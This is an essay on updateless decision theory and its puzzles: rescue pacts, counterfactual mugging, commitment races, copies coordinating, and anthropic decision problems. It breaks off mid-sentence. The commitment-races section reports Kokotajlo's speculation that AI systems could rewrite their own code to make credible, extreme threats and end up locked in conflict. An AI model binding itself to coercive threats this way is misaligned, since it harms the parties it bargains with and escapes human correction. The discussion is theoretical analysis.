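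The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued that people control themselves partly by treating each choice as evidence of what they will do later. Someone who gives in today has less reason to expect that she will hold out tomorrow, and so less reason to try. This could give Ann a selfish motive to keep her word even at a single fire that nobody else will hear about. If being able to rely on her own promises is worth 2 a day to her, and her discount factor is 0.9, losing that ability would leave her worse off by 18, which is more than the 10 she would save by staying outside. But she loses it only if she takes her refusal as a sign of how she will behave in future. If she can persuade herself that the fire was an exception, she can stay outside and still trust her own promises.

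## Choosing as if you did not yet know your role

Gauthier's constrained maximiser and McClennen's resolute chooser go into the burning building because of an agreement or plan made before the draw. An agent who chooses updatelessly needs neither, because even if she first encounters the situation when Ben is already in the fire, she can work out which policy would have looked best before she learned her role and follow it.

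### The rule

A policy π is a map from observations to actions: for everything the agent might see, it specifies what she would then do. Her prior P gives the probability of each possible world w before she sees anything. The policy is worth

V(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π)

where U(w, π) is her utility in world w if π is her policy. She finds the policy with the highest V, checks what she has actually observed, and does what the policy prescribes for that observation. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility updates instead. She discards the worlds that her observation rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and picks the best act for those.

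The two methods usually lead to the same choice. Someone going for a walk might adopt the policy of taking an umbrella if the sky is dark and leaving it at home if the sky is clear. What she does under a dark sky makes no difference on clear days, so V splits into one sum for each observation, and the policy that maximises the total also maximises each part. An updateless agent therefore learns from evidence as anyone else does. She behaves differently only when what she would do after one observation affects worlds in which she observes something else. This can happen if somebody predicts her behaviour, or if another agent reasons the same way she does.

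### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov devised a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which the two methods disagree. Omega, a being that predicts people reliably, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you to pay 100. On heads, it gives you 10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the money.

If money counts as utility, the policy of paying on tails is worth

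½ · 10,000 − ½ · 100 = 4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth 0. An agent who updates has only the tails world left to consider, where paying costs 100 and brings her nothing, so she refuses. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post about Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, explains why an updateless agent pays: her decision affects the heads world and the tails world, both have equal weight, and learning that she is in the tails world does not change the weights. The post applies the same idea to someone who wakes without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Until she finds out, she can choose as if she were waking on both days.

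For a selfish agent, the burning building has the same structure. Suppose Ben can foresee what Ann would do, and would rescue her only if she would rescue him. With a policy of going in, Ann loses 10 in the world where she is outside and gains 100 in the world where she is trapped, so the policy is worth 45 on average. If she is entirely selfish, she gives no weight to Ben's survival and goes in only because the same policy would have led Ben to rescue her if she had been the one trapped.

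Ann's reason to go in depends on Ben's foresight. If his behaviour has no connection with hers, a policy of going in lowers her expected utility by 5 whatever he does, so an updateless Ann stays outside. Let a be the increase in the probability that Ben is a rescuer if Ann is one. A policy of going in then changes her expected utility by 50a − 5, which is positive if a is above 10 per cent.

| Case | Ann gives up | She would have gained | Worth in advance if the link is perfect | Smallest a that justifies it |
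|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning building | 10 | 100 | 45 | 10% |
| Boat | 20 | 100 | 40 | 20% |
| Counterfactual mugging | 100 | 10,000 | 4,950 | 1% |

If Omega is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse, it only has to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time.

The rule does not always favour paying. Suppose Ann gets a letter asking for 10 from a reliable predictor, who writes only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she will pay. If she pays, she can conclude that she has no termites, but paying does nothing to keep them out. If there is a 10 per cent chance of termites, and they do 1,000 worth of damage, a policy of paying costs 100 in expected damage and 9 in expected payments. Refusing costs only the 100, so an updateless agent refuses.

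### What one would have bound oneself to do

Before the coin toss, Ann would deposit 100 with a lawyer instructed to hand it to Omega on tails. If she could not trust herself to pay Omega, she would accept any fee below 4,950 for this arrangement. Defenders of updateless choice ask why she should need a lawyer to make her do something she could simply do. They also point out that if she could change how she decides before the toss, she would make herself someone who pays. An agent who updates would thus want to stop updating, at least in cases like this one.

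Binding oneself in advance has two limits that updateless choice avoids. Nobody can foresee every coin toss, fire and boat she might encounter. An agent who binds herself only because of what this will cause also cannot influence predictions already made. If Omega made its prediction on Monday and Ann first thinks of binding herself on Tuesday, nothing she does on Tuesday can cause Monday's prediction, so she will commit to paying only those who predict her from Tuesday onwards. An updateless agent can wait until the need arises to work out what to do. She sets aside only how the draw turned out, finds the best policy for both outcomes, and then uses the actual outcome to see which part of the policy applies.

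She also has no reason to avoid information. An updating agent would pay almost 4,950 to avoid learning how Omega's coin had landed before she committed her money. Similarly, Ann and Ben would each have paid almost 45 to stop an accurate forecast of who would be trapped. If both are updateless and can foresee each other's behaviour, the forecast does no harm, because each still follows the policy that was best before it appeared.

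### Choosing a certain loss

The philosopher William MacAskill defends the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should choose the option that brings you the most if you know for certain what each option will bring you. Ann knows that going in will leave her with −10 and staying outside will leave her with 0. The person facing Omega knows that giving up 100 will get her nothing. It seems irrelevant that another version of her would have benefited if the coin had landed heads, since that version doesn't exist.

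Following Guaranteed Payoffs can leave someone worse off, as in one of Parfit's examples. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver who can tell whether he is sincere offers to take him to town if he will pay on arrival. Once he is in town, paying is a certain loss. If he follows Guaranteed Payoffs, he will not pay, so the driver leaves him to die. Most people would probably think it reasonable to pay. But the hitchhiker has received something for his money, so he may pay even under Gauthier's later test, which excuses Ann. Someone can therefore think it reasonable for him to pay and still refuse to pay Omega.

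The two sides agree on most of the facts: before the toss, it is better to be someone who will pay, anyone who can bind herself then should do so, and someone who pays on tails ends up 100 poorer. Some philosophers conclude that the two sides disagree only about whether to call the payment rational, but the dispute may also depend on what the agent wants. An updating agent stops caring about the heads world once she learns that it is not the real one, so paying serves nothing she values. Paying does serve an agent's values well if she continues to care about both worlds in proportion to their prior probabilities.

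This makes updateless choice easier to defend as a design for an agent than as advice to someone who already has ordinary human concerns. A designer who doesn't know how the coin will land wants an agent that pays, but a woman who has just seen it land tails can agree with the designer and still want to keep her 100.

### Whose welfare does a selfish agent count?

Before a fair draw, Ann gives equal weight to her outcomes inside and outside the building. She will have one of these roles whichever policy she adopts. The calculation is harder when her policy helps determine who will be there to carry it out.

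Suppose a hundred selfish strangers who make decisions in the same way are stranded in Parfit's desert. Reaching town is worth 1,000 to each, the fare is 100, and death is worth 0. The driver correctly judges whether each person will pay, but also picks one of the hundred at random and rescues that person regardless. If their policy is to pay, they all reach town with 900 each. If their policy is to refuse, only the person picked at random reaches town, and that person keeps the full 1,000.

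Suppose Ann is one of these strangers and has just arrived in town. She doesn't know whether she was the driver's random choice. Her reference class is the set of agents whose outcomes she averages when she doesn't know which of them she is. If this class includes everyone who was stranded, paying is worth 900 and refusing is worth 10. If it includes only those who would reach town under each policy, paying is still worth 900, but refusing is worth 1,000.

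In a LessWrong dispute about this problem, the argument for the narrower class was that a selfish agent should care only about people she might be, and someone who has reached town knows she did not die in the desert. However, every obvious way to construct such a class causes problems. Suppose Ann counts only those who would reach town under the option she is evaluating, and the driver makes no random exceptions. If the policy is to refuse, nobody reaches town, so she has no outcomes to average.

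She could instead compare two options at a time, counting everyone who would reach town under either of them. But this can make her preferences run in a circle. Imagine that Ann, Ben and Cara face three options:

- Under option A, only Ann reaches town, and Cara gets 1.
- Under option B, only Ben reaches town, and Ann gets 1.
- Under option C, only Cara reaches town, and Ben gets 1.

Nobody gets anything else. When we compare A with B, we count Ann and Ben. Only B gives either of them anything, so B is better. By the same reasoning, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

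Ann could also count everyone who would reach town under at least one available option. An option that nobody would choose can then change her decision. Suppose one option gives Ann and Ben 3 each, and another gives them 4 each. Cara gets 0 under the first and −10 under the second, but neither brings her to town. Only Ann and Ben count, so Ann prefers the second option. Now suppose there is also a button that would bring Cara to town but cause a catastrophe. Nobody will press it, but Cara now counts because it is available. The averages for the three of them are 2 under the first option and about −0.67 under the second, so Ann now prefers the first.

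The other side in the dispute recommended fixing the reference class before anyone observes anything, so that it includes all hundred strangers. An agent who expected to be stranded and could rewrite herself would choose to be someone who pays, because 900 is better than 10. This reasoning seems right for a person who will be stranded and might be any of the hundred, but it doesn't determine how much she should care about people she could never have been, even if they make decisions exactly as she does.

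The updateless rule does not specify how a selfish agent should weigh copies of herself. Imagine that a machine has a 25 per cent chance of making eight copies of Ann, in which case nine people wake, and otherwise makes none. Everyone who wakes chooses between receiving 1 if the machine made copies and receiving 1 if it didn't. If Ann adds up the gains of all who wake, the first choice is worth 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 and the second is worth 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. If she averages the gains within each world, the first is worth 0.25 and the second 0.75. Both calculations follow the updateless rule, but they use different utility functions. An agent's selfishness therefore does not determine her updateless policy, unless she is a single person who will occupy one role or the other, as in an ordinary draw.

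### How much to forget

An agent who chooses from a standpoint before her observations also has to decide how early that standpoint should be. Outside the burning building, Ann needs to set aside only her knowledge of her role. But suppose that as a child she thought she was lucky and would have put her chance of being trapped at 1 in 20. From that standpoint, a policy of mutual rescue is worth −4.5 to her, and she stays outside. From the standpoint of someone who knows the draw is fair, it is worth 45. The instruction to follow the policy that looked best under the prior doesn't specify which prior to use.

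The right standpoint may be one she never occupied. If Omega shows her that the coin landed tails before explaining the game, she never knew the rules without also knowing the result. She has to imagine what she would know without that result, and in more complicated cases there may be several ways to do this.

Forgetting becomes even stranger if Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before Ann calculates the digit, an odd or even result seems equally likely, and agreeing to pay is again worth 4,950. After the calculation, she knows that the digit could never have been different, so the 10,000 was never available. If she should pay anyway, she has to ignore what she calculated. It is not obvious how much other arithmetic she should ignore, because she needs some of it to work out which policy is best.

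### Ngo's proposals for merging agents

*Richard Ngo's Shortform* takes this forgetting to its limit. It lists five ways for a group of idealised agents to merge into one, each of which tries to fix a problem with the one before. In the first, the merged agent maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that they set by bargaining. This is inefficient if the members have different beliefs. Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 units to share, and Ann is 90 per cent sure it will rain while Ben is 90 per cent sure it will not. An equal split gives each 50. If Ann instead gets everything when it rains and Ben gets everything when it doesn't, each expects 90. The second proposal therefore lets the weights change according to how well each member predicted the future.

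This still misses some gains from acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each do something for the other because they expect the other to do the same. For example, suppose one machine wants only paperclips and another, in a separate universe, wants only staples. The first can make 1 paperclip or 10 staples, and the second can make 1 staple or 10 paperclips. If each makes what the other wants, there will be 10 of each item instead of 1. Under Ngo's third proposal, the members obey the commitments that their earlier selves would have made, which requires a kind of updateless choice. But then each member has an incentive to commit before the others and to accept only deals that favour it.

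### Commitment races

A commitment race is a contest in which each party tries to bind itself first so that the others must give way. For example, suppose Ann and Ben already know who can swim and must agree on a lottery for the seat before the boat leaves. Without an agreement, the boat leaves empty and both get 0. Each can bind themselves to accept nothing less than a 95 per cent chance of the seat, or can wait and accept whatever the other demands. If both wait, they toss a coin. The payoffs, with the non-swimmer's first, are:

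| | Swimmer waits | Swimmer binds |
|---|---|---|
| Non-swimmer waits | 50, 10 | 5, 19 |
| Non-swimmer binds | 95, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the non-swimmer thinks the swimmer will bind with probability x, binding is worth 95(1 − x) and waiting is worth 50(1 − x) + 5x. Binding is better if x is below 0.9, and the same is true for the swimmer. So if each agent thinks the other has a 50% chance of binding, both will bind and the boat will leave empty.

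In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) explains that what counts as committing "first" depends on what the agents know about each other, not on when they act. An agent who learns that the other has already committed will usually do best to give in. Agents can learn this without communicating, just by thinking about each other, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much further. They would benefit collectively from learning more, but they may commit while they know very little. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he could not commit to anything.

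Agents who only want to be treated fairly can also get into this kind of trouble. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they use different bargaining solutions to define fairness. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war. In the boat, the non-swimmer might refuse anything less than the coin toss recommended by the Nash solution, while the swimmer insists on equal expected utilities and so will not give the non-swimmer more than a one in six chance. Each thinks the other is greedy, and nobody gets the seat.

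Kokotajlo argues that a machine could bind itself by altering its own code, which would make its threats more credible and harder to take back. AI systems might therefore make threats as extreme as these, even though people rarely do. He thinks commitment races could be a serious problem, but is not certain they will be.

Updateless choice can help against a bully. Once the swimmer has bound himself to a demand, an updating non-swimmer gives in, because giving in is worth 5 and refusing is worth 0. An updateless non-swimmer can adopt a policy of refusing such a demand with probability z. Binding is then worth 19(1 − z) to the swimmer, compared with 10 from waiting, so he has no reason to bind if z is above 9/19 (about 47 per cent). If the swimmer foresees this policy, the non-swimmer never has to carry it out.

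However, the swimmer might have bound himself before thinking about how the non-swimmer would respond, or might have resolved to ignore policies of this kind. Martín Soto, who has worked on extending updateless choice to logical facts, argues that this difficulty is general. If an agent lets her action depend on what she learns about others, they can exploit that dependence, but if she doesn't, she may end up in a conflict she could have avoided. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to fear information, since her policy can prescribe whatever response looks best in advance. Soto agreed but replied that she still has to decide in advance which information should influence her, and that agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

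### Forgetting one's own values

In Ngo's fourth proposal, the members must also obey commitments they would have made behind a veil of ignorance that hid their identities and values. He argues that they would not have wanted a destructive race from behind that veil. In the boat example, someone with an equal chance of being either person expects 30 if both wait and 0 if both bind, so she would rule out the outcome where both bind.

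A thick enough veil hides beliefs as well as values, and Ngo asks how agents behind it could know what prior to use. In his final proposal, they choose a "Schelling prior", named after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate on an option because each expects the others to choose it. The prior should be easy for many kinds of agent to reason about, and nobody should be able to suspect that someone picked it to favour themselves. Ngo admits that no real agent could do the calculations needed. His proposal gives agents a reason to share a prior, but no reason to think it is accurate. If the shared prior wrongly made Ann almost certain that she would be the rescuer, she would still reject a pact worth 45.

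Soto replied that there may be several equally natural priors, perhaps five, and that the race could start again over which one to use. Suppose one prior gives Ann 60 and Ben 40, another gives them 65 and 35, and each gets 0 if they follow different priors. Ann might bind herself to the second, hoping that Ben will give way. She gains only if she is more than about 92 per cent sure that he will, since 60/65 is about 0.92. This contest is much less tempting than the one over the seat, where being 10 per cent sure was enough. But agents with overconfident priors could still ruin the agreement for everyone, and Soto sees no guarantee that such agents will be rare.

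He also argued that a veil could favour hawkish commitments by powerful agents. Suppose you are equally likely to be a powerful agent or a weak one, and that an aggressive commitment would make the powerful agent gain 1,000 and the weak one lose 100. Before you know your role, the commitment has an expected value of 450 to you. The boat is a milder example, in which someone behind the veil expects 48 if only the non-swimmer binds themselves and 30 if neither person does.

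Ngo answered that if the gains to the powerful outweigh the losses to the weak, this is the best outcome. That seems right for the boat, where the person who needs the seat is the one who made the aggressive commitment. Soto then described an agent whose utility grows exponentially with the number of paperclips. With enough paperclips, even a small probability of being that agent can outweigh everything else behind the veil. Soto said he wanted people to be happy and did not think it optimal to turn all his resources into paperclips, though someone who cared only about satisfying preferences might have to accept that conclusion.

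Ngo's answer depends on putting the utilities of very different agents on one scale, as Ann can for the two roles in the boat. An agent who doesn't know its values has no settled preferences to use for this. The Nash solution needs no common scale, so it would give the paperclip-maker only an even chance in a contest with one other agent for control of everything.

### What updateless choice leaves unsolved

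In 2023, Wei Dai listed seven problems that updateless decision theory had exposed or failed to solve, and said he was no longer sure it was on the right track. One is that people seem to care specifically about themselves and the world they are actually in. Such values change as people learn who and where they are, so a person with them would want to rewrite them in advance. Updateless theory avoids this conflict by assuming the agent has a fixed utility function. Dai also asks whether disagreements about the probability of being a particular copy are really differences in preference, as they were in the example with eight copies. If they are, he asks where those preferences would come from.

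Another of his puzzles concerns mixed populations. Suppose a share m of a large population is updateless and the rest never rescue anyone. Pairs of agents face a single burning building, and nobody can tell which kind of agent anyone else is. If all the updateless agents rescue, each expects

45m − 5(1 − m) = 50m − 5

The others expect 50m, which is 5 more than the updateless agents expect for any value of m. If m is 0.9, they expect 45 and the updateless agents expect 40. The updateless agents may still be choosing well as a group, since they would get nothing if they all refused. Their defenders can also argue that anyone can benefit from being mistaken for a cooperator. But an agent who never rescues has no reason to become updateless in this population, which weakens the argument that agents would generally rewrite themselves that way.

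Dai's remaining problems concern how agents reason about one another. Game theory becomes more confusing when players believe their choices are linked. Updateless theory assumes an agent can examine its own source code, which people cannot do, so it is unclear how they should judge whether someone else's decision depends on theirs. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to define what would follow if a program produced a different output than it actually does. Commitment races can arise over logical facts as well as observations, because an agent may lose bargaining power merely by working something out.

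Research since then has produced partial answers. In one model, agents start by demanding the best payoff they can hope for and gradually lower their demands until some of them can reach an agreement. Similar agents do well in many games, but two agents who lower their demands at very different speeds can still both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Dai replied that most of his problems remained wide open. Opinion on commitment races is also divided. An April 2025 post that links to *The Commitment Races problem* describes them in its title as a technical problem that a superintelligence could easily solve. Another, from April 2026, sets out the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave nobody worse off.

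As a compromise, an agent could ignore its observations when choosing a policy but use the results of its calculations. Ann would then pay Omega after a coin toss but not after working out a digit of pi, and she would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto doubts that other agents would all accept this restriction. If Ben commits himself before doing the calculation, and Ann then works out that he has done so, she is back in the position of the driver who sees the other car's steering wheel fly out of the window.

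## Acting together when no one can tell which agent they are

An updateless agent works out the best policy for every role, then carries out the part that applies to her. This can still fail if two agents must act at the same time without communicating, because the best act for each depends on what the other does. It can fail even more badly if they are copies, because neither may be able to tell which part of a joint plan is hers.

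### Two neighbours and two rooms

A problem of this kind can arise between people who know exactly who they are and want exactly the same thing. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, describe a burning building that differs from Ann and Ben's because helping costs the rescuers nothing. A fire has trapped one child in one room and two children in another. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, see each other approaching from opposite sides. Agnetha can break in and reach either room, but the rescue works only if Benny heads for the same room with his fire extinguisher. They can't communicate. If each child saved counts as 1 for both of them, their payoffs are:

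| | Benny goes to the two children | Benny goes to the one child |
|---|---|---|
| Agnetha goes to the two children | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Agnetha goes to the one child | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. Almost everyone can see that both neighbours should go to the two children, but this is hard to derive from the usual theory, in which each player chooses the best reply to what they expect the other to do. If Benny goes to the two children with probability q, Agnetha expects 2q from going there and 1 − q from going to the one child, so she should go to the two children if q is above 1/3. But Benny's choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her. It is a Nash equilibrium for both to go to the two children, and also for both to go to the one child. Knowing that Benny is rational gives Agnetha no reason to expect one rather than the other.

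Agnetha might assign even odds to Benny's two options because she has no evidence about which he will choose. Going to the two children then has an expected value of 1, and going to the one child has an expected value of ½. Blomberg and Petersson object that Benny can reason in the same way. If Agnetha knows this, she knows that he will go to the two children, which contradicts the even odds she started from. The philosopher Stephanie Collins has suggested that each neighbour's confidence could rise step by step from even odds to near certainty. Blomberg and Petersson accept that confidence might grow this way, but doubt that the process would be rational, since its conclusion contradicts its premise.

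Assuming even odds can also lead people away from the best outcome. Suppose two hunters each get 3 for hunting a stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, and 2 for hunting a hare. If each assumes the other is equally likely to hunt either animal, hunting the stag is worth 1.5 on average and hunting a hare is worth 2, so both hunt hares.

Another suggestion is that the better equilibrium stands out, so each neighbour will expect the other to aim for it. But the worse equilibrium also stands out, as the worse one. And if people tend to choose whatever stands out, that tendency explains what they do without showing that it is rational.

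The gap is less serious in practice than in theory. Agnetha needs to be only a little more than one-third confident in Benny, and ordinary experience of other people is enough for that. But her confidence then comes from knowing how people behave, not from assuming that Benny is rational. Even an agreement wouldn't fully close the gap. Blomberg and Petersson point out that if each neighbour asks only "What should I do?", each has reason to keep the agreement only if the other will.

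### Asking what we should do

In team reasoning, Agnetha instead asks "What should we do?" and compares the pairs of actions open to the two of them. The best pair saves two children, and her part in it is to go to their room. If Benny reasons the same way, he goes there too.

Michael Bacharach, whose account of team reasoning Blomberg and Petersson adopt, describes it as a change of agency, in which the pair replaces the individual as the unit that chooses. This is different from caring more about the group. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma might cooperate if both came to care about their total payoff. Agnetha and Benny already care about the same children equally, and the table above includes that concern, but best-reply reasoning still leaves them with two equilibria.

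Bacharach also held that people can't decide, for good reasons, to reason as a team. They do so only after something about the situation prompts them to see it from the group's point of view. Experiments have found that people act more in a group's interest after a discussion, or when they share a community or a common fate. Bacharach thought that strong interdependence, like that between Agnetha and Benny, could have the same effect, but Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested this. So team reasoning explains why the better room is the rational choice for someone who already sees herself as part of a pair, but it doesn't show that she has to see herself that way.

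Someone reasoning as part of a team may not need to know which member she is. In *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge*, Roelofs imagines Alfie and Bettie, who connect themselves so closely that they think only in terms of "we" and regard their two bodies much as other people regard their limbs. Roelofs argues that each could still be a rational agent, though critics would say that the two had merged into one. Such ignorance wouldn't harm Agnetha and Benny, because the best plan has the same instruction for both. But many plans require the agents to do different things.

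### One boat and two copies

Suppose a machine has copied Ann, and the two copies wake in identical rooms beside a boat that holds one person. If both board, the boat sinks and both drown. If neither boards, it leaves empty and both die on the shore. Escaping alone is worth 100 to the copy who escapes, and every other outcome is worth 0 to her. The payoffs for a selfish copy are:

| | The other copy boards | The other copy stays |
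|---|---|---|
| She boards | 0 | 100 |
| She stays | 0 | 0 |

Boarding is weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than staying and sometimes better. Both copies therefore board, and both drown.

Now suppose each wants one copy to survive and doesn't mind which. Boarding is no longer dominant, because someone drowns if both board. By team reasoning, the copies also quickly find the best plan, which is for one to board and the other to stay. But neither knows whether she is the one who should board. They can't settle it by thinking harder, because any argument that convinces one to board will also convince the other.

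They could each toss a coin. If each boards with probability x, and their choices are independent, the chance that exactly one boards is

x(1 − x) + (1 − x)x = 2x(1 − x)

This is highest at x = ½, where it equals ½. One copy survives half the time, so each has a one in four chance of surviving, worth 25 to her. They can't do better by both following the same strategy without a signal to distinguish them. If the copying is so exact that their coins always land the same way, they either both board or both stay, and nobody survives.

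Selfish copies also have to resist abandoning the coin. A copy who treats the other's coin toss as fixed expects 50 from boarding and nothing from staying, so she boards without tossing. The other copy reasons the same way, so both board and drown.

A visible difference between the rooms solves the problem. If one room is red and the other blue, the copies can follow the rule that the one in the red room boards and the other stays, which always saves one of them. Before they see the colours, the rule is worth 50 to each. They don't need to discuss it, because two copies who think alike will settle on the same rule, even if they choose it for a silly reason.

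The copy in the blue room has little reason to cheat. If the red copy boards, the blue one gains nothing by boarding too, since the boat would sink. She can gain only if the red copy stays behind by mistake. Let e be the chance of this, and suppose she values the other copy's life at a fraction m of her own. Boarding is worth 100e to her, and staying is worth 100m(1 − e), so she stays if

m > e/(1 − e)

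If the red copy makes a mistake one time in a hundred, the blue copy needs to care about the other only slightly more than 1 per cent as much as she cares about herself.

If there is no visible difference, the copies can create one by tossing coins and showing each other the results. When the results differ, whoever has heads boards. When they match, both toss again. Each round has an even chance of ending in a tie, so the chance that all k rounds end in ties is 1/2^k, and the chance of saving one copy is

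1 − 1/2^k

This is 87.5 per cent after three rounds and about 99.9 per cent after ten. A single round does no better than tossing in private. Showing the results helps because the copies learn of a tie while they can still break it. If they are still tied after k rounds, each can act on one last private toss, which halves the chance of failure to 1/2^(k+1).

### The identifiability problem

*Superrational* players assume that others who reason as they do will reach the same decision, so they choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. A forum post, *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories*, raises a difficulty for this idea with two games. In both, you and an exact copy of yourself each choose heads or tails. In the first game, you both get 1 if your choices match, and in the second, you both get 1 if they differ. Copies can win the first game every time, but they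 win the second only half the time if their random choices are independent, and never if they aren't.

The two games differ only in what one player's options are called. Swapping "heads" and "tails" for that player turns matching into differing. This is puzzling because in classical game theory, renaming the options doesn't change what is rational. The post concludes that superrational players must treat options differently depending on their names, and that no theory of rationality could avoid this.

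The boat example helps explain why. Suppose each copy's room has a left door and a right door, one of which leads to the boat. A builder has put the boat behind the left door in one room and the right door in the other. If both copies go left, exactly one boards, even though neither knows which of them it will be. The builder has broken the symmetry that the copies couldn't break themselves. Renaming the options for just one player has the same effect, because the copies respond to the names they see and now see different names for the same act. Button C worked the same way in Wei Dai's vaccine game, where the machine had already distinguished the original from the copy.

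One reply to the post makes a similar point about numbering the players. If both can see their numbers, player 1 can choose one option and player 2 the other. The reply suggests that this is a reason to prefer correlated equilibria, in which players act on signals from their surroundings and none of them gains by ignoring a signal. For example, when two drivers approaching a junction both want to go first, a traffic light lets each go first half the time. However, this works because the drivers see different colours. If both copies of Ann heard the same announcement, it would not distinguish them.

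Another reply compares the pennies to two problems in distributed computing, where many processors run the same program. The processors may have to agree on a value, or they may have to break a symmetry, for example by choosing a leader. Computer scientists treat these as different problems, so it isn't surprising that copies can solve one more easily than the other. Processors can sometimes use their layout to break the symmetry. If three are connected in a line, the middle one can identify itself because it has two neighbours. Otherwise, they can exchange random numbers, much as Ann's copies exchanged coin tosses.

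The post's author answers that a communication channel is useless to a perfect copy, because she could work out what she would send and know that she would receive the same message. This is true if the copies' coins also land alike. If the coins are independent, the copies stop being identical at the first toss that differs.

### The green rooms

Copies can also choose badly when they must all give the same answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Outlawing Anthropics" (2009), which prompted the reply *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, describes copies who all want the same thing. Someone will make twenty copies of you and put them in green and red rooms. A binary digit of pi that you haven't calculated serves as a fair coin to decide how many go in each color. After heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red. After tails, the numbers are reversed.

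Everyone in a green room then hears the same offer. If they all say yes, every copy in a green room receives $1 and every copy in a red room loses $3. If they all say no, nothing happens. If their answers conflict, everybody loses $50. You care about all the copies equally. The totals if everyone in a green room says yes are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in green rooms | 18 | 2 |
| Losses in red rooms | 6 | 54 |
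| Total | +12 | −52 |

Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes is worth

½ · 12 − ½ · 52 = −20

so you want every copy to say no. Then you wake in a green room. A copy has a 90 per cent chance of waking in one after heads and a 10 per cent chance after tails, so you become 90 per cent confident of heads. Saying yes now seems to be worth

0.9 · 12 − 0.1 · 52 = +5.60

and you want to accept. Every copy in a green room reasons the same way and accepts, although all of them would have rejected this beforehand.

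Yudkowsky first suspected that he had counted the gains of the copies in green rooms twice. He therefore tried a version in which an agent cares only about paperclips, and a yes creates one paperclip after heads or destroys three after tails. Saying yes is worth −1 beforehand and +0.6 after waking in a green room, so the reversal remains. He took this as a reason to think that agents who could rewrite themselves would stop updating on facts about who or where they are. But if we never reason from the fact that we exist as we do, it is hard to rule out being a "Boltzmann brain", a mind formed by random fluctuations, and he found this consequence difficult to accept.

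The reply restates the problem without copies. Twenty people who can discuss their strategy in advance each draw a marble, without replacement, from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red or the reverse. Everyone who draws a green marble hears Yudkowsky's offer. The arithmetic is the same, and someone who draws a green marble should surely be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is mostly green. Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems are equivalent.

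### Where the two answers come apart

Eighteen people take part in the group's decision after heads and two after tails. When each of them multiplies the group's whole gain or loss by her updated probabilities, the heads world gets nine times as much weight as the tails world, even though the group makes only one decision in each.

Changing how the question works shows when the updated calculation is right. Suppose each yes from a green room triggers its own separate round of payments. There are then 18 rounds after heads and 2 after tails, so the policy of saying yes is worth

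½ · 18 · 12 − ½ · 2 · 52 = +56

beforehand, and accepting is right at both times. Or suppose the experimenter picks one of the twenty copies at random and puts the question only to her, provided that she is in a green room. The policy is then worth

½ · 0.9 · 12 − ½ · 0.1 · 52 = +2.80

and again there is no conflict. In the original problem, somebody always gets the question, and the group's answer takes effect in full whether 2 people or 18 hear it.

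The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only her share of the responsibility. There are 18 deciders after heads and 2 after tails, so saying yes is worth

0.9 · 12/18 − 0.1 · 52/2 = −2

which gives the same verdict as the calculation made beforehand. The two always agree in this problem, because dividing by the number of deciders exactly cancels the extra weight that came from updating. Yudkowsky disliked the idea, though, and it does seem odd that a paperclip maximiser should care about its share of the credit. The correction is easier to justify as a way to reach the best group policy than as a moral principle about responsibility.

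The conflict would be less surprising if the people with marbles were selfish. Someone with a green marble is certain to gain $1 if everyone agrees, whichever bucket it came from, so she wants the group to say yes. But before drawing, each person expects to lose $1 from that policy. This is an ordinary clash between what people want before and after they draw their roles. Yudkowsky's case is stranger because the people in green rooms still care about the people in red rooms as much as before.

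The mistake can also have much worse consequences. In *SUDT*, a post that sets out a simple updateless decision theory, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses a coin with only a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. After heads it asks everyone to choose between H and T, and after tails it asks one person at random. Humanity survives if everyone chooses H after heads, or if the person asked after tails chooses T. Anyone who is asked should think heads about 1,000 times as likely as tails. But if they all act on this and choose H, humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival, compared with 99.9 per cent if they all choose T. *SUDT* accepts the updated probability as a description of what the world is probably like, but objects to using it to make the decision.

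### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

The green rooms always hold twenty people, so it makes no difference whether you want to raise their total or average welfare. It does matter when the number of people depends on the coin, as in the earlier example with eight copies. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) considers a fair coin toss that leads to one copy after heads and two after tails, in identical rooms. Each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

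Armstrong argues that we can find the right decision without first working out the probability of tails, using only the ordinary odds of the coin and what the copies care about. Some philosophers think this probability stays at ½, because she always knew that somebody would wake. Others think it is 2/3, because two of the three possible wakings follow tails.

Let x be the price. If the copies want to maximise total welfare, a policy of buying loses x after heads and gains 1 − x twice after tails. It is worth

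½ · 2(1 − x) − ½ · x = 1 − 3x/2

so they should buy at any price below about 67p. If they care about average welfare, they count the gain after tails only once. The policy is worth

½(1 − x) − ½ · x = ½ − x

and they should pay no more than 50p.

Selfish copies are harder to deal with, because Armstrong finds two ways to be selfish. Call the possible copies Beauty and Snow White, and suppose each has an even chance of being the only one to exist after heads. If Beauty is "physically" selfish, she cares only about her own body and gives no weight to a heads world that contains only Snow White. The policy is then worth

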